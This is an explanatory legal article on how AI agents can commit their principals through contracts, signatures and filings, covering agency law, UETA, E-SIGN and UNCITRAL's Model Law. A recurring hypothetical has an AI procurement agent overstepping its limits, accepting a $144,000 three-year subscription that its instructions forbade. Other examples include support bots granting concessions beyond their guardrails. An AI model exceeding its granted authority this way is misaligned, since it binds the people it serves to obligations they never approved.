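# AI Agents Entering Binding Legal and Contractual Commitments for Their Principals

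## What does it mean for an AI agent to commit its principal?

An AI agent is a software system, built on an AI model, that uses tools to act with little or no human review of each step. It can send email, place orders, click buttons on websites and submit forms. Some of these actions change the legal position of the *principal*, the person or organisation the agent acts for. An order can leave the principal owing money, and a tax form can put the principal on record as declaring a certain income. A *commitment* is any act that changes the principal's legal position towards others, such as a contract, a signature, a filing, a waiver, or a statement that others may rely on.

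Most of the relevant law predates AI agents. Contract law determines when two sides have an agreement, and agency law determines when one person's dealings with an outsider bind somebody else. Legislatures have since added statutes on electronic transactions. In *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, Stern and Greenwood regard it as settled that, under these statutes, software can form contracts for its users in the United States.

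The question has become practical because companies now let AI agents handle some of their affairs. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists purchases and travel booking among the tasks that agents carry out with minimal oversight. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), from the law firm Dickinson Wright, observes that an agent needs credentials, accounts and sometimes payment details to do such work. The same credentials make the agent's messages look to an outsider like the company's own. A commentary in the Czech business daily Hospodářské noviny, *AI agenti uzavřou smlouvy dříve, než je právo dožene* ("AI agents will conclude contracts before the law catches up"), warns that firms using AI in purchasing and supplier negotiations can end up with contracts that no person approved, but gives no figures for how often this happens.

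### Two meanings of "agent"

The word "agent" means different things in computing and in law. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) uses the computing sense and defines an AI agent as any system that uses artificial intelligence to pursue a goal "without a human approving each action". This definition does not depend on whom the system serves or what anyone agreed.

In the United States, the legal definition of agency usually starts from the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006). The Restatement summarizes the common law, and courts often follow it although it is not a statute. It defines agency as a fiduciary relationship that arises when one person, the principal, shows that another is to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the other consents. "Fiduciary" means that the agent must put the principal's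 interests before its own. A purchasing manager who orders stock for an employer is an agent in this sense, and so is a lawyer who settles a client's case.

Software does not meet the legal definition of an agent. Kleinberger (2011) writes in a text on US agency law that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent, even when it serves as an intermediary. Deborah DeMott, the sole Reporter who drafted the Restatement, takes the same view of AI agents in a 2026 article, which Mik (2026) reviews in *A Warning on Agentic AI*. DeMott calls such a system "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user". It is not a person, so it cannot consent to a relationship, and it has no assets to pay for the losses it causes.

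That last point affects who bears a loss. Suppose a principal allows a human agent up to $100 for a courier and the agent spends $150. If the overspend fell outside the agent's authority, the agent would owe the principal the extra $50 (Riedl and Desai, 2025, *AI Agents and the Law*). An outsider who suffers a loss because a human agent lacked authority can also sue that agent. Neither the principal nor the outsider can sue a program, so when an AI agent exceeds its instructions, the loss falls on one of them unless they can pass it on to the company that supplied the software. According to Stern and Greenwood, a company that operates a shopping agent for customers may itself be the customers' legal agent, with the duties that follow, even though its software is not.

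Lawyers still use the vocabulary of agency law for AI agents because they raise practical problems similar to those raised by human agents. Kolt (2026) uses it to identify problems of information, discretion and loyalty. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, use agency law to specify harms to avoid, but argue against applying its rules directly to software, partly because those rules rely on the threat of liability, which does not deter a program.

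The most useful idea to borrow from agency law may be its third party. As Riedl and Desai point out, the standard model in computer science has two parties, the software agent and whoever sets its objective. Agency law has three: the principal, the agent and the *counterparty*, the outside person or company the agent deals with. The counterparty may be using an AI agent too. When a human agent with authority discloses the principal, US law treats the contract as one between the principal and the counterparty, and the agent is not a party to it.

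Desai and Riedl argue that if principals could keep the profitable contracts their agents made and disavow the imprudent ones, counterparties could never rely on an agent's word, and principals would lose the benefit of having agents. The argument applies fairly well to software, since a vendor who cannot trust an automated acceptance will insist on speaking to a person.

### When two sides have an agreement

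An agreement ordinarily takes the form of an offer and an acceptance. *Contracts in United States Common Law* (Davis, 2017) reproduces the American Law Institute's definitions of both. An *offer* shows willingness to enter a bargain in a way that lets the other side fairly understand that its assent will conclude the deal. An *acceptance* is assent to those terms in a manner the offer invites or requires. US common law also normally requires *consideration*, meaning that each side gives or promises something in exchange, and terms definite enough for a court to recognise a breach.

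Several details in these rules bear on automated negotiation:

- A message is not an offer if its recipient has reason to know that the sender still means to decide later. A request for a quotation commits nobody.
- A reply that accepts only on changed terms is a counter-offer. An agent that answers "yes, but for 24 months" has usually ended the vendor's first offer and made one of its own, which the vendor can then accept.
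- Unless the offer provides otherwise, an acceptance sent by an invited medium takes effect as soon as it leaves the sender's hands. Courts developed this rule for the post, and it leaves no interval in which a supervisor could catch the letter.

Courts decide whether these things happened by an objective test, which considers outward conduct and gives private intention no weight. In the classic American case, A. H. Zehmer was in a Virginia restaurant one evening in December 1952 when he wrote on the back of a guest check that he and his wife would sell W. O. Lucy the 471.6-acre Ferguson farm for $50,000. Both Zehmers signed it. Zehmer later testified that he had been drinking, that he meant only to make Lucy admit he lacked the money, and that he had whispered to his wife that it was a joke. Lucy had not heard the whisper. The next day he arranged for his brother to take a half share, and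 then hired an attorney to examine the title.

The trial court dismissed Lucy's suit, but the Supreme Court of Appeals of Virginia reversed in *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954). Justice Buchanan held that Lucy was entitled to buy the farm whether or not Zehmer had been joking. The men had discussed the sale at length, rewritten the note so that Mrs Zehmer could sign it too, and added a condition about title. Because Zehmer's words and acts had only one reasonable meaning, his "undisclosed intention" was immaterial. The court recognised an exception where the other party knows of the private meaning.

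English courts also judge an offer by how it would appear to a reasonable person. In the nineteenth-century case *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company*, a firm had advertised that it would pay £100 to buyers if its flu remedy failed. The firm later argued that nobody should have taken the advertisement seriously, but the Court of Appeal held that a reasonable reader would have.

A spending limit in an AI agent's instructions is hidden from the other party, as Zehmer's whisper was. But Zehmer wrote and signed the note himself, so nobody doubted whose act it was. When an agent makes the deal, a court may find every outward sign of an agreement and still have to decide whether the agreement is the principal's.

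### Actual and apparent authority

Agency law settles that second question through authority. *Actual authority* is power that the principal has given the agent, expressly or by implication. Under the American Law Institute's definition, it covers what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants done, based on the principal's words and conduct.

The implied part of an agent's authority can be broad. Desai and Riedl imagine an employer who tells an assistant to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, then turns to a phone call. The assistant chooses a $150 courier over services at $100 and $75. The assistant probably had authority to choose it, given the urgency and the lack of further instructions, but would not have if the employer had set a $100 cap.

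An agent has *apparent authority*, which Commonwealth lawyers often call ostensible authority, to bind its principal when the principal's own words or conduct led a counterparty to reasonably believe that the agent had authority. It can exist even if the principal gave no actual authority. Riedl and Desai give the example of a vice-president of operations whose business card, email signature and purchase orders all carry the title. A supplier may rely on these as evidence that the vice-president has authority to make a large contract.

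Actual and apparent authority both depend on a reasonable belief that traces back to the principal. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) distinguishes them by who holds that belief, which is the agent for actual authority and the counterparty for apparent authority. Actual authority is therefore hard to apply to software, since it is doubtful that a program believes anything in the sense the definition requires. The workable substitute is to ask what the principal's instructions and settings permitted.

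DeMott thinks that apparent authority could give courts a basis for liability when a company holds out a tool in its dealings with others. Mik disagrees in part, because the doctrine assumes that the counterparty perceives two entities, and a customer who deals with an online shop's bot may perceive only the shop. Mik adds that the doctrine may be superfluous, since if the AI agent is a tool, its user is liable for what it does without any need to establish authority. The user can be liable on either account, but the two accounts give different weight to what the counterparty believed.

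### Kinds of commitment, and the actions that make them

Commitments fall into four kinds, of which the most familiar is the *contract*. Mayer Brown's *The Risks And Disputes That May Arise In Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent told to buy 10 chairs at $100 each that gets stuck in a loop and buys one chair 1,000 times, so that its principal has ordered $100,000 of chairs instead of $1,000.

The second kind is the *signature on a document*. A signature often completes a contract, but it can also bind the principal on its own, as when an agent with access to a signing account signs a release that gives up the principal's claim against a supplier.

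A *regulatory filing* goes to a public authority and may start a deadline, claim a benefit or certify facts. An agent that submits a company's annual return through a government portal commits the company, even though nobody has bargained.

The last kind is the *statement that others rely on*. Mayer Brown mentions customer-support agents that authorise returns or offer concessions beyond their guardrails. A customer who is told that a late return is acceptable may post the goods back or let another deadline pass before anyone at the company reads the message. The kinds overlap, so one message can be both such a statement and the acceptance of an offer.

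The actions behind all this are ordinary ones.

| Tool action | What reaches the outsider | What it can create |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Email reply, such as "Agreed, please go ahead" | Words of acceptance from a company address | A contract on the terms of the offer |
| Click on "I agree" | A record that the account accepted the displayed terms | A contract, including renewal or dispute terms that no employee read |
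| Order through an API (an interface by which one program sends requests to another) | A purchase request with account and payment details | A purchase, or an offer that the seller accepts by confirming or shipping |
| Form submission | A completed declaration or request | A filing, a waiver or a claim |

Only some commitments require a signature or anything like one. Under the American Law Institute's contract rules in Davis's course pack, a promise may be oral or written, or a court may infer it from conduct alone. Silence can also count as acceptance, for instance when someone takes the benefit of offered services, could easily have refused them, and has reason to know that the provider expects payment. An agent that keeps using a vendor's paid service after the vendor has quoted a price could bind its principal in this way. Withholding an e-signature account from an agent therefore does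 little to stop it from committing the company if it can still send and receive email.

Riedl and Desai are more optimistic about orders that pass through APIs. Sellers' systems check identity and ability to pay, so a purchase above the buyer's credit limit fails, and a card issuer can often reverse a mistaken purchase. These safeguards work best for retail card purchases and much less well for businesses that buy on account and pay by invoice. Riedl and Desai acknowledge that an agent can negotiate and make promises before any API is involved.

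### The $144,000 subscription

Suppose a company instructs its AI procurement agent to spend at most $10,000 an order and to accept no term over 12 months. The agent uses the company's email domain and its account with a software vendor to accept a 36-month software subscription at $4,000 a month, or $144,000 in total. The vendor never saw the limits.

The total is more than fourteen times the spending limit, and the term is three times the company's maximum. Even a 12-month term at this price would exceed the limit, at $48,000. But each monthly charge is well under $10,000, so a program that compared single payments with the limit, or an employee who saw only the first invoice, would find nothing wrong.

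The vendor received an acceptance from the company's domain, made through the company's account, but the company's instruction plainly forbade the deal and no employee agreed to it. Did the two have a contract from the moment of acceptance? If so, was the acceptance the company's own act, performed with a tool, or did the agent need authority to bind the company? It may matter whether the domain and account made it reasonable for the vendor to believe the company had agreed, and whether the vendor knew or should have guessed that software was replying. A three-year term may require a signed writing under the law of many US states, and a court would then have to decide whether a click or an email was one. If the company discovers the subscription only after its staff have used the software for a month, can it still object?

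## Can software make a contract or sign one?

Software can form a contract under US statutes of 1999 and 2000, and under a United Nations text of 2024 that covers similar ground with AI systems in mind. The US statutes largely defeat two objections that a company might raise if it regrets a deal made by its computer. The first is that a contract requires two sides to agree, and nobody at the company was thinking about this deal. The second applies where the law demands a signed writing, because two machines exchanging messages produce no paper and no handwritten name. The US statutes are much less definite about whom the contract binds.

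### The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act

The main US text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999)*, or UETA, from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, now the Uniform Law Commission. The Commission's members are state-appointed lawyers, judges and law professors, and its drafts become law only where a state legislature passes them. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, 49 of the 50 states have adopted UETA.

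Section 2 defines an *electronic agent* as a computer program, or other automated means, used "independently to initiate an action or respond to electronic records" without review or action by an individual. An *automated transaction* is one conducted at least partly by electronic means, where no individual reviews the acts or records of one or both parties "in the ordinary course". The drafters' example is a car maker whose computer sends an order when stock reaches a preset level, and a supplier whose computer confirms it. The transaction still counts as automated if an employee of the supplier reads and accepts each order, because the car maker's side runs without a person.

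The procurement agent that accepted the $144,000 subscription fits both definitions. It answered the vendor by itself, and nobody at the company routinely read its replies. Spot checks would probably not change this, since "in the ordinary course" refers to normal practice. If the agent had only drafted the acceptance and an employee had approved it, the company would have had to explain that employee's decision.

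In the official comments, which courts may consult but which are not part of the statute, the drafters call an electronic agent a tool. They write that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for its results because the tool has "no independent volition of its own". They had preset programs in mind, but thought it conceivable that AI would produce electronic agents able "to act autonomously, and not just automatically" within the act's useful life. Quoting a 1996 article by Allen and Widdison, they imagined computers that learn through experience and devise new instructions. If that happened, they wrote, courts could interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

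Both sides of a dispute could use this remark. A vendor would argue that it invites courts to keep new systems inside the definition. The company could answer that the drafters made users responsible because tools lack volition, and that this reasoning weakens once a system picks its own contract terms. The vendor's argument about the definition is stronger, because the statute does not require preset programming and its wording already covers an agent built on a language model. The remark does not address the separate question of whether the user must answer for everything such an agent does.

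### Agreement to deal electronically

UETA applies only between parties who have each agreed to conduct transactions electronically. Section 5 lets a court infer this agreement from context, including the parties' conduct, and the drafters wanted courts to read the requirement broadly. In one of their examples, Joe hands out a business card with his work email address. A recipient may reasonably infer that Joe is willing to use email for business related to the card, but not for other business. A clause consenting to electronic transactions is weaker evidence if it is buried on page three of a printed form and the buyer has never dealt with the seller electronically.

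A party that has agreed to one electronic transaction may refuse to conduct the next one electronically, and it cannot waive this right by contract. Section 5 requires both parties to have agreed to deal electronically, but neither needs to have agreed to deal with software, or even to know that it is doing so. A company that opens an online account with a vendor and corresponds by email has almost certainly met this requirement, even if software later writes the emails.

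Once the act applies, section 7 prevents a court from rejecting a record, signature or contract solely because it is electronic. The drafters illustrate the limits of this rule with two emails, one offering to buy "widgets" and the other accepting. The emails count as writings, but the deal is unenforceable under US sales law, as it would be on paper, because neither email states a quantity.

### Forming the contract and attributing it

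Under Section 14, electronic agents can form a contract with each other "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with an individual, including one acting for somebody else, such as a salesperson closing a deal with a customer's AI agent. Ordinary contract law determines the terms. According to the comment, the intention a contract requires "flows from the programing and use of the machine", so the company cannot escape the subscription just by proving that no employee knew of it.

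It also would not help the company that nobody opened the vendor's confirmation. Under section 15, a person receives an electronic record when it enters, in a usable form, a system that person has designated or uses for records of that type, even if no individual is aware of it. If the company uses the agent's mailbox for its dealings with vendors, it receives a message restating the 36-month term when the message arrives there.

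The preface to the act goes further than section 14, stating that machines "programmed and used by people will bind the user of the machine". A vendor's lawyer would certainly quote that statement, but section 14 itself provides only that a contract "may be formed". The same preface also lists *attribution*, the legal step of treating a system's action as a particular person's, among the subjects that the act leaves to other law.

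UETA's rule on attribution is in section 9. An electronic record or signature is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person", which is close to circular. The comment adds that a person's acts include those of human agents and of electronic agents, and gives three cases in which a purchase order belongs to the person it names:

- The person types his or her own name in an email order.
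- An employee, "pursuant to authority", types the person's name.
- The person's computer, programmed to order goods when inventory data fall within particular parameters, issues an order that includes the name.

In all three cases, things went as planned. The employee had authority, and the computer did what its program provided for. None involves a computer that ordered far more than its owner permitted. One could argue that this makes no difference, since a tool remains its owner's tool when it malfunctions, or that the qualifications about authority and programming are meant to limit attribution. The comment does not settle the point, because it states that section 9 "does not alter existing rules of law regarding attribution".

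Under Section 9, a party may prove attribution in any manner, including by showing that a security procedure worked. Identification numbers, encryption keys and a history of similar dealings can all help, but the act attaches no legal presumption to any of them. If the vendor shows that the acceptance came through the company's account under valid credentials, that is good evidence against a claim that a hacker sent it, but much weaker evidence against a claim that the company's own software exceeded its limit.

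Even after a record is attributed to a party, its effect depends on the context and on any agreement between the parties. Other rules may still release a party, such as the law of mistake and the narrow right that section 10 gives individuals who make errors when dealing with a machine.

### What UETA excludes, and New York's statute

A *transaction* under UETA takes place between two or more persons and relates to business, commercial or governmental affairs. This includes consumer purchases but not one-sided acts, such as making a health-care directive that involves nobody else. Section 3 also excludes wills, codicils (amendments to wills) and trusts created by will.

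A larger exclusion covers most of the Uniform Commercial Code, the body of US state law on commercial dealings. The act therefore does not apply to checks, promissory notes, wire transfers, letters of credit, investment securities or most security interests in personal property. The drafters kept sales and leases of goods in the act because, they wrote, excluding them would "largely gut the purpose" of the act. They also considered and rejected excluding real-estate and consumer contracts, though each state may add its own exclusions.

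UETA does not validate the use of software in the transactions it excludes, but it does not forbid it either. The excluded parts of the Commercial Code have their own rules, some of which already allowed for electronic practice. UETA can also cover a record for one purpose but not another. It does not make an electronic image of a check valid as a check, but the image can satisfy a law that requires a business to keep its cancelled checks.

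New York is the only state that has not enacted UETA. Its own Electronic Signatures and Records Act, also from 1999, defines an electronic signature much as UETA does and gives it the same validity as a handwritten one. But the act has no counterpart to UETA's section 14, so a vendor in New York that wants a statute on contracts made by electronic agents must look to federal law.

### The closing condition in the E-SIGN Act

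Congress passed the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act, usually called E-SIGN, in June 2000. It applies to transactions in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, which covers most business dealings. The act begins with a rule like UETA's: nobody may deny legal effect to a contract or signature solely because it is electronic. A state can displace this rule within its own law by enacting the 1999 version of UETA, or by specifying alternative procedures that are consistent with the federal act and do not favour a particular technology.

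Under 15 U.S.C. 7001(h), a court may not deny effect to a contract solely because an electronic agent took part in forming, creating or delivering it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Some secondary sources cite this provision as 7001(e), but that subsection concerns electronic records that the parties cannot retain and accurately reproduce.

The condition leaves most of the dispute between the company and the vendor unresolved. If the acceptance is attributable to the company, the company cannot object to it merely because software made it. If it is not, 7001(h) does not help the vendor. E-SIGN contains no test for attribution, not even a short rule like the one in UETA's section 9. A court has to find the test in agency law or in the principle that people are responsible for their tools.

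Stern and Greenwood are therefore right that software can form valid contracts for its users in the United States, but a user is not necessarily party to every contract the software appears to make.

### The UN Model Law on Automated Contracting

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) drafts model statutes that countries can copy into their own law. In July 2024 UNCITRAL adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, and the UN General Assembly recommended it to all states that December. The Model Law defines an *automated system* as a computer system capable of acting "without the necessary review or intervention of a natural person". The accompanying guide (UNCITRAL, 2025) explains that, because of the word "necessary", a system still meets the definition when people oversee it.

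The definition expressly includes systems that operate in a "non-deterministic manner", meaning the same input can produce different outputs. This describes most AI agents. The drafters avoided the word "autonomous" because they did not want to suggest that such systems have a will of their own.

Like UETA, the Model Law prevents a court from refusing to enforce a contract only because no person reviewed its formation. The bigger difference is in Article 7, which has an actual rule of attribution:

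1. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions, that procedure applies between them. They may have put it in a framework contract, or accepted it as part of a trading platform's rules.
2. If they have not, the action belongs to "the person who uses the system for that purpose".
3. Nobody may deny attribution on the sole ground that the outcome was unexpected.
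4. Other law determines the consequences of attribution.

The second rule is the most likely to matter for an AI agent that deals with strangers. UNCITRAL's guide explains that the rule identifies the person with the strongest link to the action, judged objectively. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its operating parameters, who benefited from the action, what kind of contract was involved, and what the parties or their trade usually did. The person need not have known about the particular action.

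In the subscription example, nearly all of this points to the company. It deployed the agent, set its limits, and stood to receive the software. The company might argue that it used the agent for the purpose of making purchases under $10,000, not this one. The words "for that purpose" give that argument some support, but it comes close to saying that the outcome was unexpected, which is not a sufficient ground under the third rule. The supplier of the agent's software would be a less likely candidate, since the guide distinguishes the person who uses a system from a third party that operates it as a service.

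Attribution here only connects an output to a person instead of to the machine. It does not decide who pays for any loss. According to UNCITRAL's guide, Article 7 is not meant to displace the law of agency, because the user may be acting for somebody else. The optional Article 8 can stop a counterparty from relying on some unexpected actions.

The drafters considered a further rule on state of mind, since contract law sometimes depends on what a party knew or intended. One proposal was to infer this from the system's design and the circumstances in which it went into operation. They dropped the idea because legal systems differ too much in what they require, and left the question to judges.

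### Has anyone enacted it?

No enactment of the Model Law on Automated Contracting has been confirmed. UNCITRAL's status overview of 1 September (UNCITRAL, 2026) shows none, but it has no column for this model law, so it is weak evidence that no state has enacted it. UNCITRAL's 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce had been taken up by more than 90 states by the time the new one was ready. Those states could add the new provisions to their existing statutes.

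*EU Commission seeks to address legal uncertainty of AI-driven automated contracts* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the European Commission was considering several options, including integrating the UN text into EU law and issuing non-binding recommendations with voluntary contract terms. The Commission expected an external study in 2026. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes another template, meant to help Commonwealth countries adopt UNCITRAL's newer model laws, including the UN text.

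The Uniform Law Commission, which wrote UETA, has announced no successor for AI agents. Its *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* (2026) lists two new drafting committees and five new study committees, on subjects such as deed fraud, the ownership of pets after divorce, and fraudulent checks. The closest topic in the Commission's *Study Committees* is the use of AI by state governments. None of the seven acts scheduled for its 2026 annual meeting is about automated contracting. A state could still legislate alone, but a uniform act usually takes years, so US courts will probably be applying UETA, which dates from 1999, to AI agents for some time.

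### Whose intent counts as a signature?

If a contract needs no signature, the electronic record only has to be attributable to the company. The three-year subscription may need a signature in many US states, because the parties cannot perform it within a year. Under Section 7 of UETA, an electronic signature can meet that requirement.

Under section 2, an *electronic signature* is an electronic sound, symbol or process that is attached to or logically associated with a record, and that a person executes or adopts "with the intent to sign the record". The drafters accept a typed name in an email, a voice on an answering machine, or a click on "I agree", if the person intends to sign. The definition is much less demanding than the EU's rules on qualified electronic signatures.

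The intent to sign must belong to a *person*, which UETA defines to include individuals, companies, government agencies and other legal entities. A program is none of these, so when an AI agent puts a company's name at the end of an acceptance that no employee has seen, a court has to find the intent in the company itself.

One way to do this relies on the word "adopts." A company can adopt a process in advance by setting up an agent to accept orders and put the company's name on them, intending every resulting record to carry its signature. The third case in the comment to section 9 supports this reading, because the drafters treated the name on the computer's purchase order as the owner's signature even though nobody had reviewed that order.

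Intent to sign "the record" is harder to find when the agent signs something of a kind the company never meant it to sign. For example, the company might give the agent an email account for scheduling meetings, and the agent might use it to accept a subscription. The drafters recognise a similar distinction for encryption keys, which a person can use to sign or "solely as an access device with no intention to sign". A login that an agent needs to read a vendor's price list looks more like the access device. Giving the agent an account on a signing service is much stronger evidence of intent, because such an account has little use other than signing.

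Our example falls between these. The company authorised its agent to buy subscriptions, and so presumably to sign for them, but only up to a limit. A court could find that the company generally intended to sign procurement contracts, and treat the breach of the limit as a question of authority. It could also hold that the company intended to sign only what it had permitted. The first approach seems more likely under the objective test, since the vendor saw an ordinary acceptance with a name at the bottom, but this is not explicit in UETA.

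### An email footer and a thumbs-up

Two cases from outside the United States show how little a signature can require. In *Neocleous v Rees* (2019), the High Court in England considered a dispute over a right of way beside Lake Windermere. The parties' solicitors negotiated a settlement by email, under which the claimants would buy the disputed land for £175,000. David Tear, the defendant's solicitor, set out the terms in an email that ended "Many thanks". His email program then added a footer with his name, position and contact details.

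English law requires a signed document for the sale of land, and the defendant later argued that an automatic footer was not a signature. Judge Pearce held that it was. Someone had chosen to set up the footer, Tear knew that the program would add it, and his "Many thanks" suggested that he relied on it to supply his name. The recipient could not tell whether he had typed his name himself.

Some of this reasoning would apply to an AI agent. A person will usually have set up the company's footer, and a recipient cannot see who or what wrote the message above it. But Tear wrote the email and knew what he was sending, whereas the people using an agent may know only that it sends emails with the company's footer.

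The second case began in March 2021, when a grain buyer in Saskatchewan, Canada, texted a farmer, Chris Achter, a photograph of a contract for 86 tonnes of flax. The buyer had signed it in ink and asked Achter to confirm. Achter replied with a thumbs-up emoji but never delivered the flax. In court, he argued that the emoji meant only that he had received the contract.

In *South West Terminal v Achter Land & Cattle* (2023), Justice Keene of the Court of King's Bench for Saskatchewan held that Achter had both accepted and signed the contract by sending the emoji. Achter had confirmed earlier grain contracts by text, with replies such as "ok" and "yup", and then delivered the grain. The emoji came from his phone number, which identified him. The judge awarded the buyer about C$82,000. The province's Court of Appeal upheld the decision in 2024, although one judge disagreed about the signature.

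Neither decision binds US courts, and both concerned something a person had deliberately sent. The flax case still gives principals a reason to monitor their agents' small transactions. If an agent has confirmed a dozen minor orders with a one-word reply and the company has paid for each, the vendor can cite that history when the agent gives the same reply to a much larger order.

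## Why can a commitment bind a company whose own policy forbade it?

A spending policy is a company's instruction to its own staff and software. Vendors are not party to it, and in ordinary dealings US and English law do not require them to ask for a copy before they accept an order. A company that wants to escape a deal its policy forbade must therefore show that its agent's acceptance should not count as its own.

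The vendor can make three arguments. It can argue that the agent is a tool, so the acceptance was the company's own act and the agent's authority doesn't matter. It can rely on apparent authority, which depends on how the company's own conduct looked to the vendor. Or it can point to account terms in which the company accepted responsibility for whatever happened through its account. No court appears to have tested any of these arguments in a case about an AI agent that broke a spending limit, so the best evidence comes from older cases about people and simpler machines.

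### The agent as a tool

The tool argument treats an AI agent as office equipment. DeMott, in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, an essay from around 2006, compares an "electronic agent" to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. In her view, a program's malfunction has the same consequences for the user as any other device's, even if neither the program's designer nor its user anticipated it. US law often excuses an employer when an employee does harm on a "frolic", an outing of the employee's own, but DeMott rejects the comparison between that employee and a malfunctioning program.

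If this argument succeeds, the company's policy doesn't affect whose act the acceptance was, because the software is treated like a calculator, which needs no authority to add up a quotation, even wrongly. The vendor still has to show that the messages amounted to an agreement, but not that anybody empowered the software to make one.

Courts in Singapore used similar reasoning in a dispute between the cryptocurrency platform Quoine and B2C2, a trader on it. According to the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, a fault cut the platform off from outside price data, and B2C2's program began to trade at a preset fallback price. Other customers' accounts then had to sell at the best price available, which was B2C2's, and B2C2 obtained bitcoin on terms about 250 times better than the market's. Quoine cancelled the trades. It argued that the programs resembled legal agents, so their knowledge of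 the absurd price should be attributed to their users. The courts disagreed. They called the programs "mere machines" and considered what the programmer had known instead.

That decision gives the vendor only partial support, because the Singapore courts relied on the programs being deterministic and doing exactly what their programmers had set them to do. Most AI agents are not deterministic, so a company could argue that the courts' reasoning does not extend to them.

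DeMott's comparisons have a similar weakness. A fax machine transmits a decision someone has already made, whereas the procurement agent chose the 36-month term itself. The US law firm FBT Gibbons says the difficulty arises when "delegated execution turns into delegated judgment". In its example, a user tells an agent to reorder the usual printer toner, and the agent buys a substitute from an unfamiliar merchant and pays extra for overnight delivery. The platform can show that the purchase complied with its substitution rule and price ceiling, but the user can still say that "reorder the usual" did not mean that.

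The vendor can reply that a company that installs software to make choices has accepted that some will be bad, and that it keeps the benefit of the good ones. This reply is persuasive when the agent makes a poor bargain within its job, but less so when the agent does something outside its job altogether.

### Apparent authority in US and English law

Apparent authority asks more of the vendor. Section 2.03 of the American Law Institute's Restatement requires three things:

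1. The outsider believes that the actor has authority to act for the principal.
2. The belief is reasonable.
3. The belief is traceable to the principal's manifestations, meaning its words or conduct.

Under Section 3.03, the power comes from the principal's own manifestation that "another has authority". Neither section requires the outsider to have lost anything. The Ninth Circuit's *Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, requires the outsider to have relied on the principal's representation to its own detriment. A vendor who discovers the problem before setting up the service might therefore satisfy the Restatement but not the instruction.

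In England, the leading case on ostensible (apparent) authority is *Freeman & Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties* (1964). The directors of a property company let one of them, Mr Kapoor, act as managing director, although they had never appointed him. He hired a firm of architects, and the company later refused to pay their fees. The Court of Appeal held the company liable because a managing director would ordinarily have the power to hire architects and the board had let him act as one.

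Lord Justice Diplock set out four conditions for binding the company. Someone must have represented to the outsider that the agent had authority to make contracts of the kind in dispute. That person must have had actual authority to manage the company's business, either generally or in the matters to which the contract relates. The outsider must have relied on the representation in making the contract. The fourth condition concerned limits in the company's constitution, but later legislation has largely removed that condition for outsiders who deal in good faith.

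Diplock thought principals most often make this representation through conduct, by letting someone act in their business with outsiders and so representing that this person has the authority such a position usually carries. *Racing UK Ltd v Doncaster Racecourse Ltd*, a barristers' note from Maitland Chambers, describes a 2004 case in which a racecourse company's chief executive signed an agreement without actual authority. The local council had not ratified the agreement (approved it afterwards), but it was still bound because its conduct had represented that he could sign.

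Nobody knows what authority an AI procurement agent "usually" has. The role is too new for a trade custom to exist, and companies set very different limits. A vendor would probably compare the agent with a human buyer in the same role, and a company would object that everyone knows software is more tightly restricted than people are. An American case about gramophone records suggests how a court might respond.

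### Limits the vendor never saw

In *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.* (1917), Edison's company hired singers for "tone test" recitals, where audiences compared a live voice with a recording of it. The company had authorised its agent to promise payment only out of the money that each recital brought in. The agent instead promised the singers unconditional payment, as was standard in the music business, and did not tell them about the restriction.

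The federal court in New York held the company to the agent's promise. As DeMott recounts, the recitals were a new kind of event, but that gave a singer no reason to suspect a payment rule that was "unheard of" for recitals. By the same reasoning, the novelty of AI agents would not by itself give a vendor reason to suspect a $10,000 limit. But if most companies were known to impose such a limit, a reasonable vendor would expect one.

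The rule follows from the test for apparent authority, which depends on what the outsider could reasonably believe from the principal's conduct. A private instruction is not part of that conduct. There is also a practical reason for the rule. DeMott suspects that in some apparent-authority cases the agent did have actual authority, but the principal regretted the deal and denied it, knowing that the outsider could not prove otherwise. Such denials would be easier still if secret limits bound outsiders. An AI agent's instructions are easier to alter than a printed policy, so a court would want dated records before believing that a limit existed at the time of the order.

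The Restatement extends this protection to outsiders who do not know a principal exists. Under section 2.06, an undisclosed principal may not rely on instructions that reduce the agent's authority below what an outsider would reasonably have assumed if the principal had been disclosed. This could matter for a purchasing agent that trades under a platform's name without revealing which company it is buying for.

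A hidden limit can still affect whether the company is bound. A vendor who knew of the limit, or had strong reason to suspect it, did not reasonably believe the agent had authority.

### What counts as a signal from the company

Much of the argument would be about which facts the company itself created. The best warning for vendors is *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express*, a 2006 federal case in Massachusetts. CSX sold old railcars for scrap to Albert Arillotta, who had emailed from a Recovery Express address. He cut the cars up in CSX's yard and took them away, and his check for $115,757.36 bounced. The firm he represented no longer existed, so CSX sued Recovery Express.

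CSX had little to rely on except the email address. Arillotta held no position at Recovery Express, which had let him use its office and email because its officers had an interest in his business. The court accepted that a company email address conveys some association with the company, but held that it does not convey power to buy a large number of railcars. If it did, the judge wrote, every employee with an address, "down to the night watchman", could bind the company as its president could.

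DeMott explains that courts treat business cards and letterhead the same way. A job title is stronger evidence because it indicates what kind of business the holder may do. If a company sets its agent's email signature to read "Procurement Manager", it has made a manifestation about the agent's authority to purchase. Putting a chatbot in its official customer-service channel is also the company's own conduct. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an article on a UK shop's chatbot and an 80% discount, applies apparent authority to such bots.

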